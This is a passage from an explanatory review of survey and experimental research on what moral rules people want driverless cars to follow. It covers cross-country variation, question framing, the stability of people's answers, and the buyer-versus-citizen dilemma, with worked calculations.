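| Speedboat, all exclusions | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedboat, with people who knew such dilemmas | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

All 12 effects are in the same direction, which is good evidence that the direction is universal. Their sizes are much less consistent. The Southern countries have the largest effect in the trolley case, and the Eastern countries have the largest in the speedboat case. When people who knew such dilemmas are added back to the speedboat sample, the effects in the three groups are almost identical. Regional weights for a machine based on one row of this table would therefore reflect distinctions that another row does not support.

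Greene also claimed that personal force matters more when the victim's death is a means to an end. The evidence for this was clear only in the West. Bago and colleagues used a *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and they treat values above 10 as strong evidence. For the trolley case, the factor was about 150 billion in the Western countries, 9.4 in the Southern ones and 0.6 in the Eastern ones. These differences may reflect sample size as much as culture, since the Western group had 2,971 people and the Eastern group only 323. Including people who had been excluded because they knew such dilemmas raised the Southern factor above three million, but the Eastern factor only to 2.9.

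Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and people's judgements, so the Moral Machine's correlation between individualism and a preference for saving more lives may not extend beyond the kind of crash the website showed.

Even a sample of 45 countries leaves out many ways of life. Most people think deliberate wrongs are worse than accidental ones, but Awad and colleagues cite research in which this distinction disappears in some small-scale societies. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua leaned less towards utilitarian answers than Canadians did. Claims about what "everyone" thinks are therefore safest when limited to people whom a viral website can reach.

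### When a collision is only a risk

Countries seem to agree more about everyday driving, where the car only shifts small risks from one person to another. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in their article *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (also the dissertation's title), measured what people in Germany want a car to do in such cases. A representative sample of 1,807 people saw a driverless car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and any collision would kill everybody involved. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and red bars on the screen showed how this chance changed.

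An invented example shows the trade-off participants had to weigh. An empty driverless car travels between a car with five people in it and a car with one, and a collision would kill everyone in the car it hits. If it stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car is one in a million, so there are two collisions and six deaths per million trips. Moving towards the car with one person might lower the chance of hitting the fuller car to 0.7 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the other to 1.6 in a million. Collisions would then rise to 2.3 per million trips, but deaths would fall to 0.7 × 5 + 1.6 × 1 = 5.1. The driverless car would therefore stay in the middle if its software minimised only collisions, but move over if the software also counted their severity.

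The German participants moved the driverless car away from the middle when its neighbours carried unequal numbers of people, but not far. When each neighbour carried one person, they left the car almost exactly in the middle. Each unit of imbalance in passengers shifted it by about 2.2 of the 99 steps, or roughly ten steps for five people against one. When participants had to imagine riding in the driverless car themselves, the shift was about 1.6 steps per unit, which was not significantly different. They were accepting extra risk for themselves, because leaving the middle made a collision more likely. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check whether they understood this, and 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the driverless car.

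In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and describe them as "strikingly similar". In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability, and the average weighting hardly differed between countries. People in no country gave cyclists a greater advantage than their vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people around the world will agree more easily on how cars should manage risk than on how they should crash.

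None of the eight countries showed the conflict between self-interest and the common good that Bonnefon and colleagues had found. They had called it a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Everyday driving may avoid this conflict because the passenger gives up so little. In the invented example, moving over adds 0.3 in a million to a passenger's chance of a collision, whereas a passenger in Bonnefon's crashes faces certain death.

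That doesn't prove that people would buy such a car. The German participants said where the car *should* drive, and Bonnefon's participants also gave fairly selfless answers to moral questions. Krügel recounts that when Bonnefon's participants imagined being passengers themselves, they still thought, though less strongly, that it was more moral for the car to sacrifice them for a larger group. The conflict appeared when they considered which car to buy.

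Some of the agreement may also arise because the task left out the features on which countries disagree. The German task varied the number of people and the type of vehicle but gave no ages, sexes or occupations, so participants couldn't favour a child or an executive. Adding risk to a dilemma doesn't seem to change people's answers much by itself. In other experiments by Krügel and Uhl, about nine in ten Americans would endanger one person to protect five, both when death was certain and when either choice carried a 1% chance of an accident. Asking people in several countries how much extra room a car should give a child would be a harder test of the global consensus.

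### How much disagreement lies within countries

National averages can be close together while people within each country disagree strongly. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers from around 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected by the International Social Survey Programme between late 2022 and early 2026. Respondents said how worried they were that machines and AI would take over many jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Only 5% to 7% of the variation in their attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

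To see what a share of 6% means, we can assume that everybody's attitudes follow a normal distribution with a total variance of 1.

1. The variance between countries is 0.06, so the standard deviation of the country averages is √0.06, or 0.245. A country one standard deviation above average therefore has a mean 0.245 higher than the average country's.
2. The variance within each country is 0.94. If you pick one person at random from each of these two countries, the difference between them has a variance of 0.94 + 0.94 = 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.37.
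3. The mean difference of 0.245 is about 0.18 of that standard deviation, and a normal distribution has about 57% of its area on the higher side. The person from the higher-scoring country therefore scores higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if countries did not differ at all.

Almost all the variation lies within countries, so where somebody lives is a poor guide to what they think, though it can be a good guide to what the majority there thinks. About 60% of people across the 29 countries were worried about jobs, but the figure was roughly 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines. The differences do not follow broad regions. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people in most other countries, while people in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions.

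An earlier poll on driverless cars found that countries differed in how many people would feel unsafe, but none leaned towards feeling safe. In 2021, according to World Risk Poll's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*, 65% of people worldwide said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver. No more than 45% of people in any country said they would feel safe.

These surveys measured comfort and worry, not views on whom a machine should harm or help, so the 5% to 7% figure does not apply to moral trade-offs. Some evidence closer to morality also points to small national differences. In Wu and Piper's *Lessons Without Borders* (2026), people from 14 language groups read summaries of the same 14 novels and wrote the moral of each story. Software then scored how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42,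 and sharing a language added only 0.011.

A rough calculation for the Moral Machine also gives a small share. If the share of choices that spared the young had a standard deviation of three percentage points between countries, which roughly fits the published plots, the variance between countries would be 0.03², or 0.0009. A single choice that spares the young 74.5% of the time has a variance of 0.745 × 0.255, or 0.19, so countries would account for about 0.5% of the total. This understates how much countries matter relative to individuals, because some of the remaining variation comes from differences between the dilemmas, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

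## How the answers change with the way people are asked

The same person can give a different answer when the question offers another option, is asked again a few days later, or concerns a human driver instead of a self-driving car. On some questions, these effects are large enough to reverse what most of the sample wants, so a carmaker can't ignore them.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

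In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of equal treatment, which the Moral Machine lacked. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain, and randomly split them into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether a car should be programmed to save children and kill elderly people or to do the opposite. The other group could also answer that the car should treat children and elderly people equally. Each question concerned a single feature, so nobody had to weigh age against the number of deaths.

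The answers of the group forced to choose whom to save closely matched the Moral Machine's. In the other group, which could also choose equal treatment, that was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the forced group saved the women, but 97.9% of the other group chose equal treatment. If the two groups think alike, as random assignment makes likely, at least 85.6% of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would save the women when forced to choose but prefer a car that ignores sex.

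The preference for sparing females was one of the weakest in the Moral Machine, even though the figure of 87.7% makes it look strong. When a question mentions only sex, anyone with even a slight leaning has to act on it, so the percentage measures how many people lean towards women rather than how strongly they do.

People may have liked the third option because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray asked another 843 Americans, this time with a third option under which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who were obeying the law over those who were breaking it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as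 the number of people, while the other also considered age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car.

Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wants racist cars. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who would put forced-choice results straight into a car's software, because an average of those choices doesn't show whether a preference is a principle people would defend or a bias they would be ashamed of.

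### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the way people are asked can affect the results. But they point out that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on another basis, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If millions had done so, the survey would have found no preference about age.

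Some arithmetic shows the limits of this defence. Suppose that some visitors ignored age, sparing the younger group half the time, while the rest always spared the younger group. The AMCE for age would then equal the share of visitors who always spared the younger group. An AMCE of 0.49 would mean that 51% ignored age, which is the largest share possible if everybody answers the same number of age dilemmas and nobody favours the old. But in Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. If 80% of the Moral Machine's visitors had held that view and acted on it, the AMCE could not have exceeded 0.2. So either the visitors were unlike Bigman and Gray's respondents, or many people who endorse equal treatment as a policy still save the child when they have to choose. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, because the respondents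 whom Bigman and Gray forced to choose also favoured the young.

Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the third option, which could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". That sounds much worse than treating them equally. They note that the more neutral wording in Bigman and Gray's second study cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. This is a large effect for a change in wording, but clear majorities still favored ignoring gender, fitness and status.

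Their main evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team answers from 585,531 people.

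| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Clear preference for the young | About 80% for equal treatment | Clear preference for the young |
| Sex | Weak preference for females | 97.9% for equal treatment, 92.6% with the second wording | Equality the most common answer |
| Status | Preference for executives over homeless people | 84.7% for ignoring status, with the second wording | Equality, contrary to the dilemmas |

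The two teams' data are therefore consistent on sex and status once people can ask for equality. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have exposed an implicit bias against low-status victims, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. They still disagree with Bigman and Gray about age.

The sliders are weaker evidence on age than they appear to be. Each one started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas the visitor had just judged, so leaving it alone repeated the earlier result. One of the nine sliders was moved by only 190,862 people, about a third of the total. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at those who had moved each slider, which strengthens the evidence. But these people had also just judged 13 dilemmas about which lives to save, and they were the same self-selected volunteers.

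A government that wanted to follow public opinion could safely have cars ignore sex and status when choosing whom to spare. On age, the public's answer depends on whether people are asked to choose a general policy or judge a particular crash. The policy question is closer to what a programmer needs to know, but people can more easily answer it without picturing the child the policy would kill.

### Asking the same person again

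A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should get a donated kidney. People judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results come from two studies, with 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, after the team dropped those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

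In the second study, one repeated pair looked like this:

- Patient A would gain ten years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week, and is underweight.
- Patient B would gain 20 years of life, has no elderly dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week, and is obese.

Patient A received 52.9% of the choices. The team defined a person's *stability* on a pair as the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often, so the minimum is 50%. Average stability was 86.4% on this pair and between 85% and 88% on the other two controversial pairs. It was above 99% on pairs where almost everybody agreed. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

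These figures make people look more consistent than they are. If someone picks Patient A 86% of the time, the chance that two of their answers will differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

People seem to have changed their minds mostly on close calls, rather than through carelessness. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the pair above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal according to the weights estimated from their other answers.

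Boerstler and colleagues studied kidney allocation rather than crashes, but they cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement of a trolley-style sacrifice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, found similar instability among 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. If those who did were more conscientious, the true figures are higher.

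Random changes of mind shrink a majority without reversing it, so a national vote on a lopsided question is fairly safe. If 60% of the public really favours Patient A and everybody gives the opposite answer 14% of the time, a survey would record 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or 57.2%, for Patient A. These changes do more damage to software that copies one person's choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on each participant's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. The models for people with the least stable answers also tended to get worse over time.

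Some changes may not be random. Over the sessions, many of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case a machine should follow their later answers, or getting tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

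### Rules that a weighted sum misses

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. They compared the explanations with the usual model of such choices, which multiplies each feature of an option by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the higher score. Noothigattu and colleagues also used this kind of model for the Moral Machine.

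Half of the interviewees reasoned in ways that this model can't represent. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they wouldn't weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they thought the danger became serious. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another, so that a patient's children mattered only if the patient was young.

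A weighted sum would misrepresent the views of someone who thinks that having at least one child is worth ten extra years of life and that more children add nothing. It has to give every child the same value, perhaps five years.

| Choice | The person's scores | The model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| One child and 10 years, or two children and 7 years | 20 to 17, so the first patient | 15 to 17, so the second patient |
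| No children and 17 years, or one child and 10 years | 17 to 20, so the second patient | 17 to 15, so the first patient |

The model gets both cases wrong by giving too much weight to the second child and too little to the first. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because no single weight per child fits the person's rule.

It is less clear how often such errors change a decision. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, flexible models that can represent thresholds predicted about nine in ten of a person's choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that first simplify each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to none or some, and then combine the simplified features. These models are at least as accurate as earlier ones, and people can read their rules and object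 to them. The interviews are also imperfect evidence, since people often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining them.

The practical danger for a car is in cases that the survey hardly covered. A model that gives each person a fixed weight might accurately predict people's choices about groups of one to five, but a programmer couldn't assume that the same weight holds for a busload of people.

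### Driving instead of reading

People might also choose differently when they are driving. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual-reality car moving at 36 kilometres an hour through fog. They had four seconds to choose a lane, and would hit someone or something whichever lane they chose. The analysis covers 189 people, two-thirds of them men, with an average age of 24.

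Almost all of the 189 participants drove into the smaller group. Seven hit two people to spare one, and seven hit six to spare one. Most participants spared younger characters over older ones, even when the adult was kneeling and no taller than the child, so the children's height doesn't explain the result. Putting the lone person on a pavement made surprisingly little difference.

In the last set of trials, one lane ended in a chasm and the other held between two and seven people. About half of the participants were consistently willing to drive off the edge even for the smallest group, and across the whole sample, willingness levelled off at five or more people. But sacrificing themselves was easy, because they only had to press an arrow key and nobody was in danger.

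The results on numbers and age resemble those of written surveys, which is mildly reassuring. But Faulhaber and colleagues didn't give a comparison group the same dilemmas in writing, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the medium matters. The experiment also measured what drivers do in four seconds, not what they think is best on reflection. Fifteen people quit because they felt sick or disagreed with the set-up. If some quit because they refused to choose whom to hit, their view is missing from the results, much as the wish for equal treatment was missing from the Moral Machine's.

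Some participants in the simulator said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. According to Faulhaber and colleagues, a driver who believed this could choose to hit the group to stop the car, risking injury to several people, rather than plunge to certain death. They also suggest that participants may have spared children partly because a child is more likely to die when hit by a car. In both cases, people were filling in probabilities that the experimenters had left out. Somebody who recorded only which lane participants chose would mistake a belief about how dangerous a collision is for a view about whose life matters more. A car that combined weights based on those choices with better estimates of the danger would then be using the wrong weights.

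### Judging a car and judging a driver

The Osnabrück team offered its results as a guide for driverless cars, which assumes that people want a car to do what a driver would do. Bovesi, Calabretto and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge drivers and cars alike in *The autonomous vehicle dilemma*. They gave an international sample of 353 people realistic accident scenarios online, and varied who made the decision, what it was, and how many pedestrians and occupants were involved. People preferred decisions made by human drivers to those made by cars, and seemed to give the number of lives saved a different weight when judging drivers than when judging cars.

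This might be a bias in favour of humans, or it might reflect admiration for self-sacrifice. A driver who swerves into a wall to save pedestrians gives up their own life, whereas a car that does so kills its passenger. Bovesi and colleagues say that further studies need to separate the two explanations.

Bruno and colleagues (2023) asked 183 participants to judge 12 written dilemmas each, six as the driver of an ordinary car and six as a passenger in a driverless one. The manoeuvre that saved more people would also save the participant in some dilemmas and kill them in others. Participants endorsed the manoeuvre more often when a human was driving, and also when it would save their own life. They considered it less moral when it required their own death.

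However, Bruno and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which people expected driverless cars to minimise deaths even more than they expected human drivers to. The two findings may be compatible, since Bruno's participants had to imagine sitting in the car, and people can expect a machine to minimise deaths without liking it. But surveys about human drivers and simulator studies of them may not give the right settings for a driverless car.

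### Whether a machine should decide at all

All these studies ask what a machine should do, and most assume that it should be the one deciding. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) asked whether people expect an AI or a human to do the job more ethically. In the study, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour but could make more money by being lax. Half read that the company had adopted outside rules and needed someone to apply them, and the other half read that it had no rules yet and needed someone to decide what was acceptable. Everyone then compared an AI with a human on a slider from 0 (the human would produce more ethical outcomes) to 100 (the AI would).

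People were more open to AI applying rules (an average of 46.9) than making them (34.5), but neither average favours AI. Opinion on applying rules was roughly balanced, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41 to 53 (153 people, standard deviation 38.4). For making rules, the interval runs from about 29 to 40, a clear lean towards the human. The large standard deviations mean that many people felt strongly one way or the other.

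The two groups also gave different reasons. In the rule-applying group, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the rule-making group. In the rule-making group, 52% said that moral questions need a human, compared with 33% in the rule-applying group. The scenario may have made the AI more appealing because it stressed that the company could profit from cheating. A driver about to hit a pedestrian has no comparable reason to bend the rules, except to save their own life.

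People in the kidney interviews had similarly mixed views. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful, and one liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare people the guilt. But 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, and many thought a human should make the final decision.

A hospital can arrange that, but a car with a second left before impact can't. The closest substitute is for people to set the rule beforehand and the car to apply it. This only partly resembles the role in which Nyilasy and colleagues found people evenly split, because the car would still have to interpret the scene itself.

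## What owners and users want for themselves

When a survey asks which rule a driverless car should follow, most people answer as citizens. Bonnefon and colleagues found that Americans wanted something different as buyers. If that finding is right, a carmaker that bases its software on public judgement could end up with a car that people admire but don't buy.

### Six surveys of Americans

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the published article, lists 1,928 participants in total. The participants, who were not a representative sample, lived in the United States and were each paid 25 cents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

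The first two surveys measured moral judgments. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), their median rating for the most moral program was 85. Fewer of them, 67%, expected carmakers to program cars that way. In the second survey, 451 people considered sacrificing the passenger to save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was already strong at five. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports a nearly identical result for one life against one, where 77% chose to protect the passenger.

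In the third survey, 259 people answered questions about buying cars. Some had to imagine a family member riding with them, and even they rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, with an average between 54 and 66 out of 100 (95% confidence interval). But their median likelihood of buying was 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for the utilitarian one, which would kill them and their relative.

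In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs three times, to rate how moral each program was, how much they wanted it in other people's cars, and how much they wanted to buy it. A program that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got median scores of 50, 50 and 33. A program that would kill one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. So participants didn't mind owning a car that would kill one person to save more, as long as they weren't the person killed.

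The last two surveys were about the law. The 376 people in the fifth gave self-sacrifice a median morality rating of 70, whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, but average support for enforcing it by law was below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when an algorithm would save ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth survey, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car with and without a regulation requiring it to minimise deaths. The medians were 21 with the regulation and 59 without it.

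These numbers come from people who had never owned such a car and had just imagined dying in one. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the last gap reflects opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not persist.

### Why each buyer's choice makes things worse

The table illustrates this social dilemma with invented figures for one person's yearly risk of dying in traffic, in deaths per million people. It assumes that everyone owns a driverless car and is sometimes a pedestrian.

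| | All other cars are utilitarian | All other cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| **My car is utilitarian** | 9 | 11 |
| **My car is self-protective** | 8 | 10 |

Whatever everyone else buys, I am safer in a self-protective car. It lowers my risk from 9 to 8 if nobody else buys one, and from 11 to 10 if everyone else does. The same is true for every other buyer, but if we all buy self-protective cars, we each face a risk of 10 instead of the 9 we would face if none of us did.

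The harm is easy to miss because it is spread across so many people. Let *s* be the share of cars that are self-protective, and suppose that risk rises linearly with *s*. An owner's risk is then 9 + 2*s* in a utilitarian car and 8 + 2*s* in a self-protective one, and the average risk across all owners is 9 + *s*. A buyer who switches to self-protection therefore lowers their own risk by 1 and raises other people's risks by a total of 2. In a country with 50 million cars, each person's share of that increase would be too small to notice.

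People who never ride in a driverless car face no such dilemma, because they simply want other people's cars to be utilitarian.

Laws often solve problems of this kind. Bonnefon and colleagues mention laws requiring vaccination before school, which some parents resist because they see a small risk to their own child and overlook the larger risk to other children. But their fifth and sixth surveys suggest that people would also resist a law on crash software, and might respond by not buying the car.

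### How a safer rule could cost lives

Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year per million people, self-protective cars would cause ten, and utilitarian cars nine. Now treat the medians from the sixth survey as if they were the shares of people who would switch to a driverless car:

- **Without the regulation**, 59% switch to self-protective cars, and the average is 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 100 = 46.9 deaths.
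- **With the regulation**, 21% switch to utilitarian cars, and the average is 0.21 × 9 + 0.79 × 100 = 80.9 deaths.

The regulation makes each driverless car safer but the country much more dangerous, because fewer people adopt the cars. If it put off even one person in a hundred, adoption would fall below the break-even point of 58.35% and total deaths would rise. If the utilitarian car caused only five deaths instead of nine, the break-even point would still be about 56%. The margin is small because the rule affects only rare crashes, while replacing a human driver makes every trip safer.

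The medians don't tell us how many people would buy the car, though. A median of 59 means that half of the participants rated their likelihood of buying at 59 or higher. If only people who gave a rating of at least 80 bought the car, the two medians would be consistent with 40% buying without the regulation and 5% with it. They would also be consistent with 10% buying in both cases, and then the regulation would save lives. The surveys give a reason to worry about adoption, but we can't estimate the loss from them.

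The law might also change the opinions of people who oppose it. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, studied a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people, and found evidence that a law can influence people's moral intuitions about the decision. Surveys taken before there is a law could therefore overstate the opposition afterwards. A government that sets the rule and then surveys the public to see if it chose well will also partly be measuring the rule's effect on opinion.

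### Seeing the crash from both sides

Bonnefon's participants always imagined themselves as the passenger. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik point out that every buyer is also a pedestrian, at least when getting out of the car. They argue that imagining only the passenger's position created the conflict between what people approve of and what they buy.

They tested this in three experiments with 300 people each. In the first two, participants read about a car with one passenger heading towards ten pedestrians. Half were told that a particular person was the passenger, and half that this person could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. The person was either the participant or a stranger. Participants then divided £50,000 between a car programmed to swerve, killing the passenger, and a car programmed to stay on course.

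| Person in the scenario | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, first experiment | £10,040 more for self-protective | £30,027 more for utilitarian |
| Participant, second experiment | £5,973 more for self-protective | £28,360 more for utilitarian |
| Stranger, first experiment | £10,640 more for utilitarian | £32,813 more for utilitarian |
| Stranger, second experiment | £11,307 more for utilitarian | £30,813 more for utilitarian |

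In the top row, people who pictured themselves only as the passenger spent about £20,000 on the utilitarian car and £30,000 on the self-protective one. Those who pictured both roles spent about £40,000 and £10,000. The third experiment asked how willing people were to buy and ride in each car. Picturing both roles reversed the preference in the same way, even when people imagined a family member with them.

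These effects are large and they repeated, but it is less clear that they apply to buying a car. Someone who might be either the passenger or a pedestrian in a crash is in effect choosing a program for a car that could belong to anybody. A real buyer chooses a program for one car, and will be inside it in nearly all of its crashes. When the buyer is on foot, the danger comes from cars whose programs other people chose. The payoff table already assumes that buyers are sometimes pedestrians, so reminding them of this doesn't change its numbers, and the self-protective car is still the safer purchase. Martin and colleagues recommend that carmakers present both perspectives in their advertising. That could work on people who want to do their share, but a competitor could advertise the 8 instead.

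The experiments are better evidence of which rule people would accept for everyone, though the motive is uncertain here too. Martin and colleagues describe the odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian as even, which would make either program equally dangerous to the participant. But the scenario, as they quote it, gives no odds. A participant who assumed an equal chance of being any of the 11 people would have one chance in 11 of dying if the car swerved and ten in 11 if it stayed on course, and could choose the utilitarian car out of self-interest alone.

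### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Philosophers call this kind of exercise the *veil of ignorance*. You choose a rule without knowing which of the affected people you will be, so you can't tilt it in your own favour. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments using this exercise, with 6,261 participants in total. People who had first said what they would want from behind the veil gave more utilitarian answers to an ordinary version of the same dilemma than those who had not, including on a policy question about driverless cars.

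In the driverless-car exercise, participants learned that they would have a one-in-ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and a nine-in-ten chance if the law made it stay on course. Martin and colleagues object that the instructions told people to answer selfishly and that swerving was plainly safer, a criticism that *Moral Decision Making* repeats. Both points are true, but the exercise is supposed to work this way, because the veil makes a selfish choice impartial by giving the chooser an equal chance of being each person. More interestingly, the effect carried over to the later question, after the veil was removed. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring on the first answer, thinking in probabilities and ordinary perspective-taking cannot explain this.

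Their driverless-car question was about policy, so it bears on the opposition to regulation in Bonnefon's fifth survey rather than the reluctance to buy in the third. A government could use the exercise to build support for a common rule, but it would still have to find out whether people who support the rule during the exercise also support it when shopping for a car.

### How much passengers care

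Other studies suggest that people want self-protection less than the medians of 50 and 19 imply. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes research by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's. Most people in the passenger's position still favoured sacrificing the passenger, although they were making moral judgements rather than buying a car.

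*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) comes closer to what a customer feels, because it measured how much people would like, trust and use cars with different programs. When one passenger and one pedestrian were at risk, people preferred the car that protected them. When several pedestrians were at risk, people in most conditions had no preference between a car that protected them, one that protected others and one that chose at random. This weakens the case for the social dilemma, which arises only when protecting the passenger would kill more people than it would save.

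Krügel and Uhl's German risk survey and their eight-country study support the same conclusion. The German passengers' shift away from the safest position was statistically significant in five of the eight situations where the neighbouring cars carried unequal numbers of people. Krügel and Uhl compare this to people being more willing to enter a burning building to save a child if they have some chance of getting out.

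The German result is weakened by its sample, because 4,104 people started the survey and only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly could finish it. The others may have thought less carefully about the risks, as many car buyers do. Still, the stakes in this survey are much closer to those of a real purchase than Bonnefon's are. In the payoff table, a buyer who chooses the utilitarian car takes on an added risk of one in a million a year, and plenty of people accept larger risks for a shorter commute.

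The most direct test of what people would buy is a choice experiment by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*. They asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose between hypothetical driverless cars that differed in whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was liable for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and the price. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. Cars were substantially more attractive when accidents were less likely, and when the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

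An average effect near zero can result from opposite preferences that cancel out. If half the respondents wanted the car to protect the driver and half wanted it to protect the pedestrian, the average would be zero even though everyone cared. Kim and colleagues found differences of this kind, with men, city residents and people with lower incomes more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. But opposite preferences would not cause the collapse in demand that the regulation paradox requires, because a rule that put off some buyers would attract others.

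The Korean result may differ from the American one because of the country, the ten years between them, or the method, which seems the most likely reason. Bonnefon's participants judged a car by the single crash in which it would kill them, while the Korean participants saw the crash rule alongside the price and the overall accident risk, as a customer would. In the invented example, replacing a human driver prevents about 90 deaths per million and the choice of crash rule affects one, so a buyer who ignores the crash rule and looks at the accident rate weighs the two about right.

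### Who should choose the setting

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose leaving the decision to the person in the car. The passenger would turn a control to altruistic, impartial or egoistic, and the car would carry out that choice in a crash. Part of the argument is legal. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life can often plead *necessity*, a defence for people who face serious danger that they did not cause and cannot otherwise escape. A programmer who decides in advance that a car will kill several people to save one is in no danger, so it is doubtful that the defence would apply. Contissa and colleagues think a passenger who set the control might be able to plead necessity, but could still owe damages.

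In a more refined version, the passenger can set the control anywhere between the two extremes, giving their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1 and another person's life a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the smaller result. The table shows three cases in which swerving endangers the passenger and staying on course endangers a pedestrian.

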